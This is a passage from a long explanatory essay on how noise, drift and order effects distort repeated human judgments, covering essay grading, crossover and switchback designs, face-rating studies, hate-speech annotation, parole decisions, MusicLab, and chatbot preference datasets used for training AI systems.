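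For choices between two options, a simple model turns agreement into a measure of noise. If someone picks her favoured option with probability p each time, independently, she agrees with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, so one answer in five would go against her own preference. (This assumes that everyone picked a side on both occasions. The chatbot study also let people answer "about the same", which would count as a change.)

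This noise makes preferences look weaker than they are. If 70% of people favour one option and everyone goes against their preference a fifth of the time, only 62% will choose it. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton and colleagues use repeated tasks to correct for such errors in surveys where people choose between profiles that differ in several respects.

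Someone with low agreement can therefore still have a preference. In the chatbot study, people who first called an answer "much better" chose the same side again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The researchers then tested their model of people's preferences only on the "much better" comparisons, because these were more consistent. But the simple model predicts 59% agreement for someone who favours one answer 71% of the time, which is a weak but real preference. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 11 points even if we treat all 75 answers as independent, and they came from only ten people.

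### Noise or drift?

Repeats can show which way answers changed as well as how often. Noise should produce changes in both directions, while drift should produce more in one direction than the other. Zamaraeva and colleagues had reason to check for drift, because reading the same phrase in hundreds of sentences might make it annoying. The first annotator reported becoming more irritated by it.

The repeated items don't show this drift. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, but with so few changes, only a large drift would have been detectable.

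Overall agreement also overstates consistency when one label is rare. The first annotator called about 9% of the sentences annoying. Someone assigning that label at random at the same rate would change it on about 13 of 80 repeats, and the first annotator changed it on seven. The labels were more stable than random ones, but much less stable than 76% agreement suggests. The second annotator used the label on about 7% of sentences and changed it on two repeats, compared with about ten expected from random labelling.

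Both labels for a repeated sentence came from the same batch, so the repeats couldn't be used to detect a change between batches. The second annotator found 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch, but 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Repeating some sentences from the first batch in the second would have shown whether the annotator had become stricter or the new sentences were worse.

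### Accidental repeats

Repeats sometimes occur by accident. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched for them in PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these, or 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the exchange was exactly the same, and the ratings differed by 35 points on average. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Large reversals therefore happen, but we can't tell how often from these cases, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for differing by at least 15 points, which excludes exact repeats that got similar ratings.

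Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They attributed 25 to the person having no real attitude, as with the greeting, and 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot. They attributed four to measurement problems, such as careless reading, and considered only one a genuine preference that was not yet settled.

The sorting depends largely on what the exchange was about, and the ratings could have other explanations. Because of carryover, a person with a perfectly stable view of greetings might rate a polite one 100 after a string of rude answers and 10 after a string of brilliant ones. To check for this, an analyst would have to look at what each person had rated just before.

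A second data set, PluriHarms, has no exact repeats, but some of its prompts closely paraphrase others. People rated each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100. Among 281 pairs of ratings for prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 71% were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

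Paraphrases make it harder to copy an earlier answer, but they add another possible reason for a difference between ratings. The two reactor requests use different technical terms, and the person may have understood only one request. In that case, the person could have a fixed opinion about sabotaging reactors and still rate the two requests differently.

Discarding raters who contradict themselves may replace one distortion with another. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and excluding the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could produce part of this pattern, because someone who gives 100 to nearly every prompt has little room to be inconsistent. Someone who always leaves the slider at the top without reading the prompts would also look consistent, so consistency alone can't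 show that a rating reflects a preference.

### What the records leave out

PRISM and PluriHarms are unusual because they include repeated items, which make such comparisons possible. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used data sets for training AI systems on human feedback, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

The repeats that do exist are hard to use because other information is missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that an analyst of such data can typically see the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater preferred. The records often include the time of the judgment but don't reliably identify the rater. They usually omit what the rater had seen before, how long she had been working, whether she had taken a break and how heavy her workload was.

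Without the rater's identity, two conflicting answers to the same question could come from two people with different tastes, so subtracting one from the other no longer removes the item's value. A time stamp doesn't help much, because the analyst still can't reconstruct any one rater's stream. If the records identify the rater but omit what she had seen before, the analyst can measure how much her answers changed, but can't divide the change among carryover, position and noise.

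Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that the missing information matters. They propose that stressful or distressing work shifts what raters prefer, and that raters working under the same conditions may shift together. Averaging over many judgments would tend to cancel the effects of each rater's state if those states varied independently around stable preferences, but it would not remove a shared shift in one direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and report no evidence that it has happened. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers.

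## What does a randomized order add?

Rereading a pile of essays in the same order only repeats the order effects. If the evaluator shuffles the pile first, each essay's position and the essays that come before it are random.

In the loosening story, where every essay is worth 6, essay A is equally likely to get a 6, a 7 or an 8 if the order is shuffled, so its average answer is 7. Whatever the order effects are, a score from a random order is an unbiased estimate of the average answer. But it is a single draw, so the grader will still write down 6, 7 and 8, and the essay that comes last will still look best. Shuffling stops the error from favouring any particular essay in advance, but doesn't make it smaller.

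Shuffling also makes the preceding essay independent of the evaluator's state before she read it, as the lagged-item test requires. The test then measures the preceding essay's average effect across the states she was in, so opposite effects in the morning and the afternoon could cancel out.

Randomizing the order of the items doesn't randomize the judge's preceding answer, because she chooses it. A generous mood raises her scores for both item A and the next item, B, so the two scores can be related even when the order is random.

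### Two essays in two orders

Medical researchers face this problem in crossover trials, where each patient takes two drugs in random order. Comparing each patient with herself cancels out lasting differences between patients, but the first drug may still be working when the second one starts.

Suppose two groups of evaluators read two essays and give these average scores:

| | First score | Second score |
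|---|---|---|
| A-first group | 6 (essay A) | 7 (essay B) |
| B-first group | 7 (essay B) | 7 (essay A) |

The four averages depend on five unknowns: the overall level, the difference in generosity between the groups, the effect of coming second, the difference between the essays, and the carryover (strictly, how much more B adds to the next score than A does). Different explanations therefore fit equally well. For example, B may be one point better than A and add one point to the next score. The same averages would result if B were half a point better, whichever essay came second gained half a point, and the B-first group were half a point more generous.

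The usual analysis subtracts each person's score for A from her score for B. The difference is 1 in the A-first group and 0 in the B-first group, so the average is 0.5. That average equals the true gap if the groups differ in generosity, but is only half the true gap if there is carryover.

Random assignment makes the groups equally generous on average, so a large enough trial would rule out a difference in generosity. The first scores would then give the fresh answers, and the difference between the groups' total scores, 14 and 13, would give the carryover. But practice may still raise the score readers give A and not the score they give B, so that any experienced reader gives both essays a 7. With only two essays, the trial can't separate the effect of reading B first from the effect of reading any essay first.

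In a small trial, even random groups may differ by chance. In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed that analysts first test for carryover by comparing the groups' totals. They would then use all the scores if they found no carryover, and only the first scores if they did.

The pre-test in this plan is insensitive because the totals include all the lasting differences between people. Suppose each group has 25 evaluators, and that their leniency and the noise in each score both have a standard deviation of one point. A carryover of one point would shift the estimated gap between the essays by half a point, or 2.5 standard errors. But the pre-test, run at the usual 10% level, would detect the carryover only about 42% of the time.

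In 1989 Freeman showed that the procedure also misleads when there is no carryover. The pre-test gives a false alarm when one group happens to have unusually high totals. The analyst then relies on the first scores, which are part of those totals and so probably differ by chance too. If the essays in the example are equally good, a false difference appears in 5% of the trials that pass the pre-test, which are 90% of the total, and in more than a third of the 10% that fail it. The overall error rate is about 8% instead of the intended 5%.

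### Sequences in which everything follows everything

A longer stream can separate the effect of an item from the effect of the one before it if the evaluator reads some items more than once. Suppose she reads three essays in the order A A B A C B B C C A. Each of the nine possible ordered pairs, including each essay followed by itself, occurs exactly once.

In the contrast story, the essays are worth 6, 6.5 and 7.5, and any essay gains half a point when it follows a weaker one. Leaving out the very first score, the sequence produces these results:

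| | After A | After B | After C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Essay B | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.67 |
| Essay C | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.83 |
| Average | 7 | 6.83 | 6.67 | |

The bottom row shows the contrast effect: scores fall as the preceding essay gets better. In the preference story, all three entries in that row would be 7. If carryover added an amount that depended only on the preceding essay, the right-hand column would give the exact gaps between the essays, since each essay follows A, B and C once. Here the contrast effect depends on both the current essay and the preceding one, so the column slightly exaggerates the gaps.

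The differences are small compared with the noise. If each score has a standard deviation of one point, the evaluator would need 24 passes through the sequence for the gap of a third of a point in the bottom row to equal two standard errors.

The sequence doesn't balance position either. Excluding the opening score, the average position is 5.33 for A and B and 7.33 for C. If her standard loosens by 0.1 points per essay, C gains an average of 0.2 points over A and B.

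Statisticians developed balanced orders for experiments in which treatments have lingering effects. In 1949 E. J. Williams published designs that balance the orders across several people. For example, four evaluators could read four essays in the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each essay appears once in each position and once immediately after each of the others, and nobody reads an essay twice. Researchers still use such designs. *Test-retest reliability of task-based and resting-state blood oxygen level dependence* used one to order the tasks that people performed in a brain scanner.

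Finney and Outhwaite described balanced sequences for a single continuous stream in 1956, and Geoffrey Aguirre adapted them to brain imaging in 2007. *Seeing the world through non rose-colored glasses*, a brain-imaging study of facial expressions, used one with nine kinds of trial. The sequence needed 9² + 1 = 82 trials for each kind to follow itself and every other kind once. Each kind also appeared once in every successive set of nine trials, so none was concentrated early or late in the stream. Three essays are too few for a sequence with both properties.

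The length of the sequence grows with the square of the number of items. *Dissociating task difficulty from incongruence in face-voice emotion integration* used 25 stimuli in sequences of 626 trials each. An evaluator with 30 essays would need 901 readings, and would remember many of her earlier scores long before the end. These sequences also balance only the immediately preceding item. De Bruijn sequences, used in recent imaging work such as *Representational similarity analysis reveals cue-independent spatial representations for landmarks and self-motion cues*, can include every possible run of a chosen length. For three essays and runs of three, that takes 29 readings instead of 10.

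### Switching one evaluator back and forth

Carryover may last longer than a single item. Technology companies deal with this in switchback experiments, which alternate a single unit between two treatments over time. A ride-hailing company can't test a new fare on half the drivers in a city, because their behaviour would affect the other half, so it randomly switches the whole city between the old fare and the new one.

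*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) shows how to do this without a model of the outcomes. The method could measure how an evaluator's scores depend on whether essays are typed or handwritten. Coin tosses at various points in the stream would decide the format. The main assumption is that an essay's format stops affecting her scores after m more essays. Her scores may otherwise change over time in any way, so learning and fatigue don't bias the estimate if they would have happened whatever the format.

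If m is 2, the analyst uses a score only if that essay and the two before it had the same format. She then weights each score by dividing it by the probability that the coin tosses would produce that run. The weighted difference is an unbiased estimate of how much higher the average score would be if every essay were typed rather than handwritten.

Coin tosses need to be rare enough to leave usable runs but frequent enough to give many independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues prove that, for 120 periods and m = 2, the schedule that does best in the worst case tosses a fair coin before periods 1, 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 117. In their simulations, tossing before every period instead made the average squared error about 30% larger.

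Setting m too high increases the variance of the estimate, while setting it too low can bias it. In one set of simulations, carryover lasted two periods and the true effect was 3. Assuming three periods still gave the right answer on average, but raised the variance from 8 to 12. Assuming one period gave an average estimate of 2, because the analysis ignored the influence of the treatment two periods back.

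To test m, the assumed length of carryover, Bojinov and colleagues run two experiments on comparable units, or on the same unit at widely separated times. They might design the first for carryover that ends after one period and the second for carryover that ends after two. If carryover ends after one period, both experiments estimate the same effect, so a large difference between their results is evidence that it lasts longer.

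Testing when carryover ends takes a lot of data. In simulations where the shorter assumed carryover length was wrong and would give an effect of 6 instead of 9, the p-value was 0.35 with 120 periods per experiment, 0.16 with 1,020 and 0.04 with 2,010. Each figure comes from a single simulated comparison, but Bojinov and colleagues also advise having more than 100 times as many periods as the assumed carryover lasts. A test on a few dozen essays would provide almost no information about when carryover ends. For the urn evaluator, it never ends, because each answer permanently changes the urn's contents.

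A switchback experiment's estimate also combines the effect of the current essay's format with carryover from earlier formats, so it doesn't measure stable preference alone. In the simulations, direct and delayed effects of 2, 1 and 1 gave the same result as effects of 1, 1 and 2, which have the same total. A company deciding whether to adopt a new fare permanently wants that total, but someone studying preference wants only the direct effect. *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) considers both and finds that the best schedule becomes more complex when estimating the direct effect has higher priority.

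Adding evaluators gives more data. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes designs with separate coin tosses for each unit, and notes that a schedule chosen for the worst case may not be the best under typical conditions.

### The last face and the last rating

Psychologists have often studied order effects by asking people to rate faces in a random order. They usually find that each rating moves towards the previous rating (assimilation) and away from the attractiveness of the previous face (contrast).

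In the first experiment of *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018), 25 women rated 80 male faces twice each on a scale from 1 to 8. Each face's baseline value was its average rating from a separate group. With the other influences held fixed, each extra point in the previous rating raised the current one by 0.21 points, while each extra point in the previous face's baseline value lowered it by 0.23. The previous face had a negative effect for all 25 women, and the previous rating had a positive effect for 24.

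But if we hold the last answer fixed, slow drift can look like contrast. An extra point of baseline value raised a face's own rating by 1.09 points. If each woman's standard simply drifted, with 21% of any deviation lasting until the next face, the estimated effect of the previous face would be −0.21 × 1.09, or −0.23, which is almost exactly what Huang and colleagues found.

Because the order was random, their figures also give the total effect of the last face, including any effect that came through its rating. One extra point in the last face's baseline value directly lowers the next rating by 0.226 points. It also raises the last face's own rating by 1.094 points, which raises the next rating by 0.213 × 1.094 = 0.233 points. The total effect is 0.007 points, which is practically zero. Either contrast and assimilation almost cancelled each other, or neither was present and the women's standards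 drifted.

Two of the later experiments are evidence that drift isn't the whole explanation. When people learned each face's baseline value after rating it, contrast disappeared but assimilation only weakened. If drift alone caused both effects, neither could disappear without the other. Assimilation also weakened when people spoke their ratings instead of pressing a key, which suggests that it came partly from a tendency to repeat the last key press.

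An earlier design made it easier to separate the effect of the last rating from that of the last face. Pegors, Mattar and colleagues alternated between two questions in *Simultaneous perceptual and response biases on sequential face attractiveness judgments* (2015), as Penn Today's *Penn study sees changing faces of beauty* (2015) explains. People rated the attractiveness of one face, the darkness of the next woman's hair, and so on. Hair darkness was unrelated to attractiveness, so a high number for dark hair didn't mean that the face was attractive. Attractiveness ratings moved towards the number just given for hair and away from the attractiveness of the previous face, as measured by a separate group.

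This comes close to randomizing the previous answer, because the random order of the faces determined whether the previous woman had dark or fair hair. But people's own hair ratings also reflected their state, so someone who was using high numbers for a while would rate both hair and attractiveness high. An analyst could avoid this problem by using the separate group's hair ratings to predict the next attractiveness rating.

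Huang and colleagues report that Pegors and colleagues found no order effects when people alternated between rating faces and rating the temperature of places. A general drift in how people use numbers would have produced order effects there too. Huang and colleagues also report that showing the previous face for longer strengthened contrast but not assimilation, as one would expect if contrast arises in perception and assimilation in the response.

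In *Love at second sight*, 16 women made yes-or-no judgments of randomly ordered faces and were more likely to call a face attractive when it followed an attractive one, which is the opposite of contrast. The analysis estimated the effect of the last face without adjusting for the last answer, so drift is a less likely explanation. The study also found no sign that the next face, which the women hadn't yet seen, predicted their current judgment. The scale may explain part of the disagreement with studies that found contrast, since a yes-or-no answer is easy to repeat by pressing the same button. Whatever the reason, the size and direction of carryover in one rating task are a poor guide to another.

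### Order effects in labelled text

People who label text for AI systems also judge long series of items. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found evidence in 2017 that crowd workers' labels depended on the preceding items, and Beck and colleagues found in 2024 that annotators' judgments changed with the order of the material.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomized the order of the questions in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that involved labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In two versions, people answered the question about either hate speech or offensive language for up to 50 tweets, then went through the same tweets again with the other question.

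| | Tweets labelled offensive | Tweets labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked in the first pass | 59.0% | 33.5% |
| Question asked in the second pass | 54.4% | 31.8% |

Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute these gaps to the order of the questions, but it doesn't show why the order mattered. By the second pass, people were more tired, but they had also already read the tweets and applied the other label to some of them. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as one possible explanation for the poorer labels in the second pass.

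Two other versions asked both questions about each tweet before the next tweet appeared. The second question came only one screen after the first, so fatigue can hardly explain a difference between these versions, and any difference is better evidence of carryover from the first question. People labelled 29.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 28.2% when it came second. Kern and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but it is only about two standard errors in a simple calculation that treats every label as independent. An earlier experiment they cite found a much larger gap, with 46.6% when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

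Annotators sometimes notice carryover themselves. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had people rate 1,000 texts in a random order from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator said in an interview that, after several subjective texts in a row, she may have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. Her impression might be wrong, but because the order was random, the ratings could be used to test it.

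### Asylum decisions

Few institutions randomize the order of their cases for research, but in some real settings the order is close enough to random to be informative. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three settings, a decision in one direction made the next one less likely to go the same way, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases.

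The negative sign makes this result more convincing than a positive one would be. Lasting differences in leniency and slowly changing moods both make a judge's successive decisions more alike, so they would tend to hide the pattern that Chen and colleagues found. However, adjusting for each judge's leniency using a short record can create the same bias that made three fair coin tosses appear to alternate, and an analyst has to avoid this.

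Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is due to end. Their slides compare coin tosses as people often imagine them, with never more than two heads or tails in a row, with a real sequence of the same length that includes runs of five heads and five tails. Similarly, a judge who has just granted asylum several times may feel that the next case is likely to be weak. The effect was stronger after longer streaks, as this explanation predicts. It was also stronger when decision-makers had less experience or weaker incentives to be accurate.

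A random order makes the previous case random, but not the previous decision. A strong case makes approval more likely and may also make the next applicant look weak by comparison. Contrast with the last case and a reaction to the last decision would then produce the same pattern, and Chen and colleagues say they can't completely rule out contrast. Separating the two would require something that changes the last decision without changing how strong the last case looked, as the hair-darkness question did for ratings of faces.

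### Parole hearings

In the best-known study of order effects in court, the cases were not heard in random order. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied Israeli parole hearings. Two food breaks divided each day's hearings into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The data covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days, according to the extract in Good Authority's *Jerome Frank vindicated*.

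Fatigue relieved by rest could explain a drop this large followed by a full recovery, but Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they were less likely to get parole at any time of day, so the cases late in a session may have been weaker to begin with. Danziger and colleagues maintained in *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011) that the effect persists. Statistical adjustments can account for recorded differences between cases, such as whether a prisoner had a lawyer, but not for unrecorded ones.

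Glöckner (2016) re-examined the finding with a simulation. Timing could produce a similar drop even if judges never tired and the cases came in random order. Suppose a session lasts 30 minutes, a favourable ruling takes 10 minutes and a refusal takes 5. Half of all prisoners deserve a favourable ruling, and the judge always rules correctly. If the next case won't fit into the time left, he takes his break and leaves that case for another day.

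| Place in the session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable rulings | 50% | 50% | 50% | 36% | 17% | 0% |

A session has a sixth case only if the first five were all quick refusals, and the sixth must then be a refusal too. After the break, the rate returns to 50%. Shuffling the cases doesn't prevent this, because the judge decides when to stop based on which case comes next. A fair test would need to fix the number of cases in advance or compare only the positions that every session reaches. Here those are the first three, and the rate is the same in each.

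## What would replays from the same starting state add?

Even when the essays are shuffled, each evaluator reads them in only one order, because she can't reread them as if for the first time. A replay would remove this limit by returning her to the exact state she was in before she opened the first essay, then having her read them in a different order.

For the essays that got 6, 7 and 8, a replay starting with C would help separate the three explanations, because C would get 8 under preference, 6 under loosening and 7.5 under contrast. The first score in any replay is a fresh answer, so three replays that each start with a different essay would give a fresh answer for every essay, apart from noise. If each score has a standard deviation of one point, the analyst would need 16 replays starting with C for the gap between 7.5 and 8 to equal two standard errors.

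The reset has to restore everything the evaluator brings to the first essay, but chance events after that point must be free to differ. If they were repeated too, a replay in the same order would produce identical scores and would not show how much scores vary by chance.

A reset also restores her starting mood. If she was a point too strict that morning because she had slept badly, she will be a point too strict at the start of every replay, and the analyst can't detect this by running more replays. Comparisons between essays are unaffected if her strictness lowers every score equally, but a bad night might make her especially impatient with dense essays, which would distort the comparisons. To learn what she thinks on an ordinary day, the analyst would need replays from several starting states and would have to decide which days count as ordinary.

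### Telling the urn from a fixed probability

Replays distinguish the urn evaluator, whose every answer to a repeated question makes the same answer more likely next time, from the steady evaluator, who always says yes with the same probability. If the steady evaluator's probability is 0.7, her share of yeses approaches 70% in every replay. The urn evaluator starts every replay with one ball of each colour, so her share might approach 20% in one replay and 90% in the next. Across many replays, her long-run shares would be uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%.

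Even two replays would usually be enough to tell the two evaluators apart. If each replay had 100 answers, the steady evaluator's two shares would differ by more than 14 percentage points at most about 5% of the time, while the urn evaluator's would do so about 74% of the time.

With many evaluators, replaying each one's first answer twice would be enough to tell urn evaluators from steady ones. An urn evaluator gives either first answer with probability one half, so her first answers in the two replays match half the time. If the steady evaluators' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their first answers match two thirds of the time.

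From replays we can also work out what the urn held at the start, which we can't do from one stream. If it held seven yes balls and three no balls, the long-run share of yes answers would average 0.7 across replays, with a standard deviation of 0.14. In general, if the urn starts with N balls and a share m of them are yes balls, the long-run share has mean m and variance m(1 − m)/(N + 1). The mean shows which way she leaned before her first answer, and the variance shows how easily her answers moved her.

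Differences between replays don't prove that her own answers caused them. A chance event outside the task, such as a conversation that permanently changes her standard, could also make replays end differently. The analyst could check by forcing her first answer. The urn evaluator's long-run share of yes answers would average two thirds across replays if she had to say yes first, and one third if she had to say no. An evaluator who responds only to outside events would have the same average in both cases.

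### How many replays?

Ten essays can come in 3,628,800 different orders. If an essay's score can depend on every essay before it and on their order, there are 9,864,100 possible pairings of an essay with the sequence before it, and the analyst would have to replay every order to observe them all. Even with perfect resets, the analyst has to assume some limit on the evaluator's memory.

| What can affect the score, besides the essay | Average scores to estimate | Replays needed |
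|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| The essay just before it | 100 | 10 |
| The last two essays | 820 | At least 90 |
| All earlier essays | 9,864,100 | 3,628,800 |

Of the 100 scores, 10 are for essays that come first and 90 are for ordered pairs of different essays. Each replay supplies one score for a first essay and nine for pairs, so ten replays are enough if the analyst uses one of Williams's balanced designs, which cover each case once. With the same noise as before, running the whole design 16 times would give each of the 100 averages a standard error of a quarter of a point.

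One-step memory is a strong assumption, because it rules out learning and fatigue as well as longer carryover. If the previous essay's effect can also vary with position in the stream, the number of averages rises from 100 to 820. With replays, the analyst can at least test the assumption by comparing B's average score in the orders C, A, B and D, A, B. If the two averages differ, the first essay still affects the score two places later.

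An analyst can estimate the average answer from a random sample of orders, even if the judge's memory has no limit. If an essay's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across replays in random orders, including noise, the average of 100 replays has a standard error of 0.15 points.

### Taking a long break

Researchers can't return a person to an earlier state, so they have to use substitutes for a true replay. The simplest is to let the evaluator rest for a few weeks and then give her the same essays in a new order. This works as a replay only if her state returns to what it was, and a partial return can be misleading.

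Suppose her standard loosens by one point per essay, all three essays are worth 6, and a month's break undoes only half of the loosening. After three essays she is three points too generous, and after the break she is still 1.5 points too generous. If C now comes first, she gives it a 7.5, the same score the contrast story predicts for a perfect reset.

Starting the second session with essay A would expose the problem, because A is the only essay she has already scored from a fresh start. She gave it a 6 then, so a 7.5 this time would show that her state hasn't fully returned. A second 6 would be reassuring but not conclusive, since she might remember her first score.

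Some effects may outlast any practical break. Sharot and colleagues reported that choosing between items still affected people's ratings two and a half years later. However, *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) questions the timing of the control condition.

### Using different people

Another substitute is to give each order to different people who have never seen the essays. If the analyst assigns the orders at random, averaging each person's first score by essay gives the group's average fresh answer for that essay, and comparing scores across orders gives the average order effect.

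The group's average may not describe anyone in it. If half the readers would give A an 8 and B a 6, and the other half would do the reverse, both essays average 7 and the group seems indifferent, although every reader has a clear preference. Order effects can cancel in the same way.

The group's average order effect is an unreliable correction for one evaluator's scores, because her own order effect may differ from it. Suppose a large experiment shows that readers' standards loosen by half a point per essay on average. Correcting for this changes her scores from 6, 7 and 8 to 6, 6.5 and 7, so C still looks best. But if her own standard loosens by a full point per essay, the essays are equally good to her, and the correction removes only half the error. If her standard is constant, the correction introduces an error.

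### People who forget

Someone who can't form new conscious memories could read the same pile every morning as if it were new. This would be a reset only if the judgments she has forgotten don't affect later ones.

*Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues, 2001) tested 12 patients with amnesia and 12 people of similar age. Each person ranked 15 art prints, then chose between two pairs of them, one with the prints ranked 4th and 10th and the other with the prints ranked 6th and 12th. Later the person ranked all 15 again.

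| | Patients with amnesia | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the chosen pair | Up 1.13 ranks | Up 0.86 ranks |
| Average change in the rejected pair | Down 1.20 ranks | Down 1.12 ranks |
| Spread | 2.33 ranks | 1.98 ranks |
| Correctly recalled whether they had chosen a print | 44% | 91% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last row, which covers only prints that people correctly recognised as part of the choice. The patients could not remember what they had chosen, but their rankings moved towards their choices as much as the other group's did. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that a choice can change what people like even if they don't remember it, perhaps because the change happens as they choose.

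If that is right, amnesia doesn't reset a person. But the spread could be an artefact, as Izuma and Murayama point out, because the experiment has the same flaw as all traditional free-choice studies. The patients also ranked a second set of prints twice without choosing between any of them, and those rankings showed almost no spread. That comparison doesn't remove the flaw, because without a choice there was no extra information about which prints the patients really preferred.

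Chammat and colleagues repeated the test with the missing control, in which people choose only after both ratings. Their 12 patients, who had mild cognitive impairment that mainly affected memory, rated holiday destinations. They showed a large spread when they chose after the first rating and before the second, but for forgotten choices the spread was no larger than when they chose after both. The data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Choosing seemed to change ratings only when people remembered the choice, and this was also true of healthy people.

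This is better evidence than the earlier study's, though it comes from a small group with milder memory loss. It also relies on sorting choices into remembered and forgotten ones after the second rating. Someone who has forgotten a choice might guess that she chose the destination she now likes more. If so, some forgotten choices that changed her preferences would be counted as remembered. Chammat and colleagues partly addressed this with a stricter analysis that also considered whether people felt they remembered, and found the same pattern.

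Even if forgotten choices have no lasting effect, amnesia resets only part of a person's state. A patient who has forgotten the last twenty essays can still be tired from reading them.

### Nine worlds of music

The closest thing to a real set of replays used groups instead of individuals. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, MusicLab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, while visitors to the ninth saw no counts.

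Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. We can think of the group in each world as one evaluator giving a series of answers, with the download counts as memory. Resetting the counts to zero erases that memory completely, which nobody can do with a person's memory.

Each world had different people, so some differences between worlds would arise by chance. In the first of two experiments, each world with visible counts had about 700 visitors, who made around 830 downloads, or about 17 per song. At that level, chance alone would typically move a song's total by about four. Salganik and colleagues therefore put twice as many people in the ninth world and repeatedly split them at random into two halves, to see how much two groups of the same size would differ without influence.

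In both experiments, the worlds with visible counts differed from one another more than these halves did. Salganik and colleagues used a song's share of downloads in the ninth world as a measure of its quality, but this share only loosely predicted the song's success in the other worlds. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

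The gap between popular and unpopular songs was also wider in all eight of these worlds than in the ninth. Someone who saw only one of the eight would have concluded that visitors strongly agreed about which songs were good, when much of that agreement came from copying.

The second experiment listed the songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid, and the worlds diverged further. *Bit by Bit*, Salganik's later account, describes the ordered list as a much stronger signal. Stronger influence is the natural explanation for the greater divergence, but the two experiments also recruited somewhat different people, with women making up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. Comparisons between worlds within each experiment don't have this problem.

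A model can fit a single record very well and still be wrong. In the ninth world, visitors couldn't see what anyone else had downloaded, so one visitor's downloads couldn't have influenced another's. Gelastopoulos and colleagues fitted an urn model that assumes such influence to that world's record, with one ball for each song at the start and about 0.3 of a ball added after each download. The model matched the songs' shares of downloads very well in every quarter of the experiment.

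Replaying the ninth world would have exposed the error. Under the fitted urn, the songs start out equal and chance in the early choices determines which become popular, so different songs would lead in each replay. Each song's long-run share would average 2.1% across replays, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 percentage points. If visitors instead choose independently, the same songs would do well every time.

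Splitting one world's download record in half cannot replace a replay. Even if an urn process had produced the downloads, two random halves would agree closely, because the same early luck shaped both.

MusicLab measured only the influence of one visitor on another. Each visitor could also listen to several songs in a row, and any carryover from one song to the next was present in all nine worlds.

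### Fresh copies by definition

Some philosophical definitions of human judgment include a perfect reset. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed one in his 2012 formalization of indirect normativity. It uses a mathematical description of a particular person to define what that person would conclude after thinking for a very long time in an idealised setting. Some of his later posts describe a person who, while answering a question, can put smaller questions to copies of herself, who can do the same. Each copy starts from the same state, so no question can affect the answer to another unless someone passes the information on.

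Such definitions stipulate the starting state and pick out a target. For the essays, the target would be the fresh answer in the later posts and something closer to a settled answer in the 2012 version. Nobody can run the copies, so the definitions don't provide a measurement of that target, and an analyst who accepts one still has only the scores of 6, 7 and 8.

The choice of target can also have unwanted consequences. If essay B took two paragraphs from essay A, a fresh copy of the evaluator who reads only B can't notice, so she will score B higher than an evaluator who has read both would. Asking the copy which essay is better would solve this, but she would have to read both essays in some order, so order effects could return within a single question.

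### Simulated evaluators

A language model can stand in for a human annotator, and an analyst can reset it exactly by clearing its context. The analyst can then easily run all 120 orders of five essays and measure precisely how the model's scores depend on order.

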